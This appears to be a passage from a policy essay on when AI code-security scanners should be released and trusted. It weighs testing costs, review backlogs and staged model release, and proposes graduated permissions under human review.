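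A large seller can afford strict testing for each major release, but a small open-source project can't. The acceptance test above takes five runs on each original and one on each of its four variants, or 2,700 runs for 300 flaws. Testing the fixed versions too doubles this to 5,400. At $10 per run, the limit in one of the CyberGym-E2E experiments, the total would be $54,000, plus the cost of collecting the flaws and checking the variants. Shared test sets would reduce the cost, but developers could tune their tools to them.

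Delaying a tool's release also hurts defenders. Epoch AI cites Palo Alto Networks' claim that frontier models did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Holding back a defensive tool hinders attackers less than defenders, because attackers can download open models. In Echo's test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run, compared with $303 for Mythos, and found validated issues that Mythos missed.

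But faster discovery helps only if someone can deal with the results. Contrast's scan of a separate application with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each and $72 an hour, reviewing them all would cost about $128,000. Contrast concedes that many would not merit review, so $128,000 is closer to an upper limit for that scan than a normal bill. More careful scanning shifts cost from review to model fees, which Contrast estimated at $43,000 to $107,000 for running its multi-agent scanner on the same codebase.

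Teams are already slow to fix security flaws. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Contrast's monitoring data, in which the average application has 106 known findings in its own code and teams fix 3.4 a month. At that rate, clearing the list would take about 31 months even if nothing new appeared. The most severe flaws take an average of 92 days to fix. A tool that adds hundreds of unconfirmed reports to such a list may delay the most important repairs, so releasing it early doesn't necessarily help defenders.

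Laboratories already release some models in stages. IANS Research's *Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners, partly at the request of the Trump administration. Limiting access to a powerful model addresses the danger that it will help attackers, but it doesn't show whether the model's verdicts are reliable unless the partners measure this and the laboratory publishes the results.

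The evidence favours basing the standard on what the tool is allowed to do. An advisory assistant can reasonably go to users early if the seller publishes the tool's measured recall and precision and tells users that a clean result doesn't mean the code is safe. The same tool can run alongside an existing merge process without affecting it, so that a company can compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers on real changes. A tool should have to pass a strict test before it can approve changes without a human reviewer, and that permission should start with the types of flaw on which it performs best. A gate that can only block changes needs less proof of recall than one that replaces human approval, because reviewers can still catch what it misses.

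A human reviewer who receives 3,560 findings can't check them all carefully, and requiring someone to click "approve" adds little if that person has no time to read the patch. A company should therefore limit the number of reports or patches to what its reviewers can handle, measure how often they catch deliberately planted errors, and reduce the tool's permissions if that rate falls or an update fails the retest.
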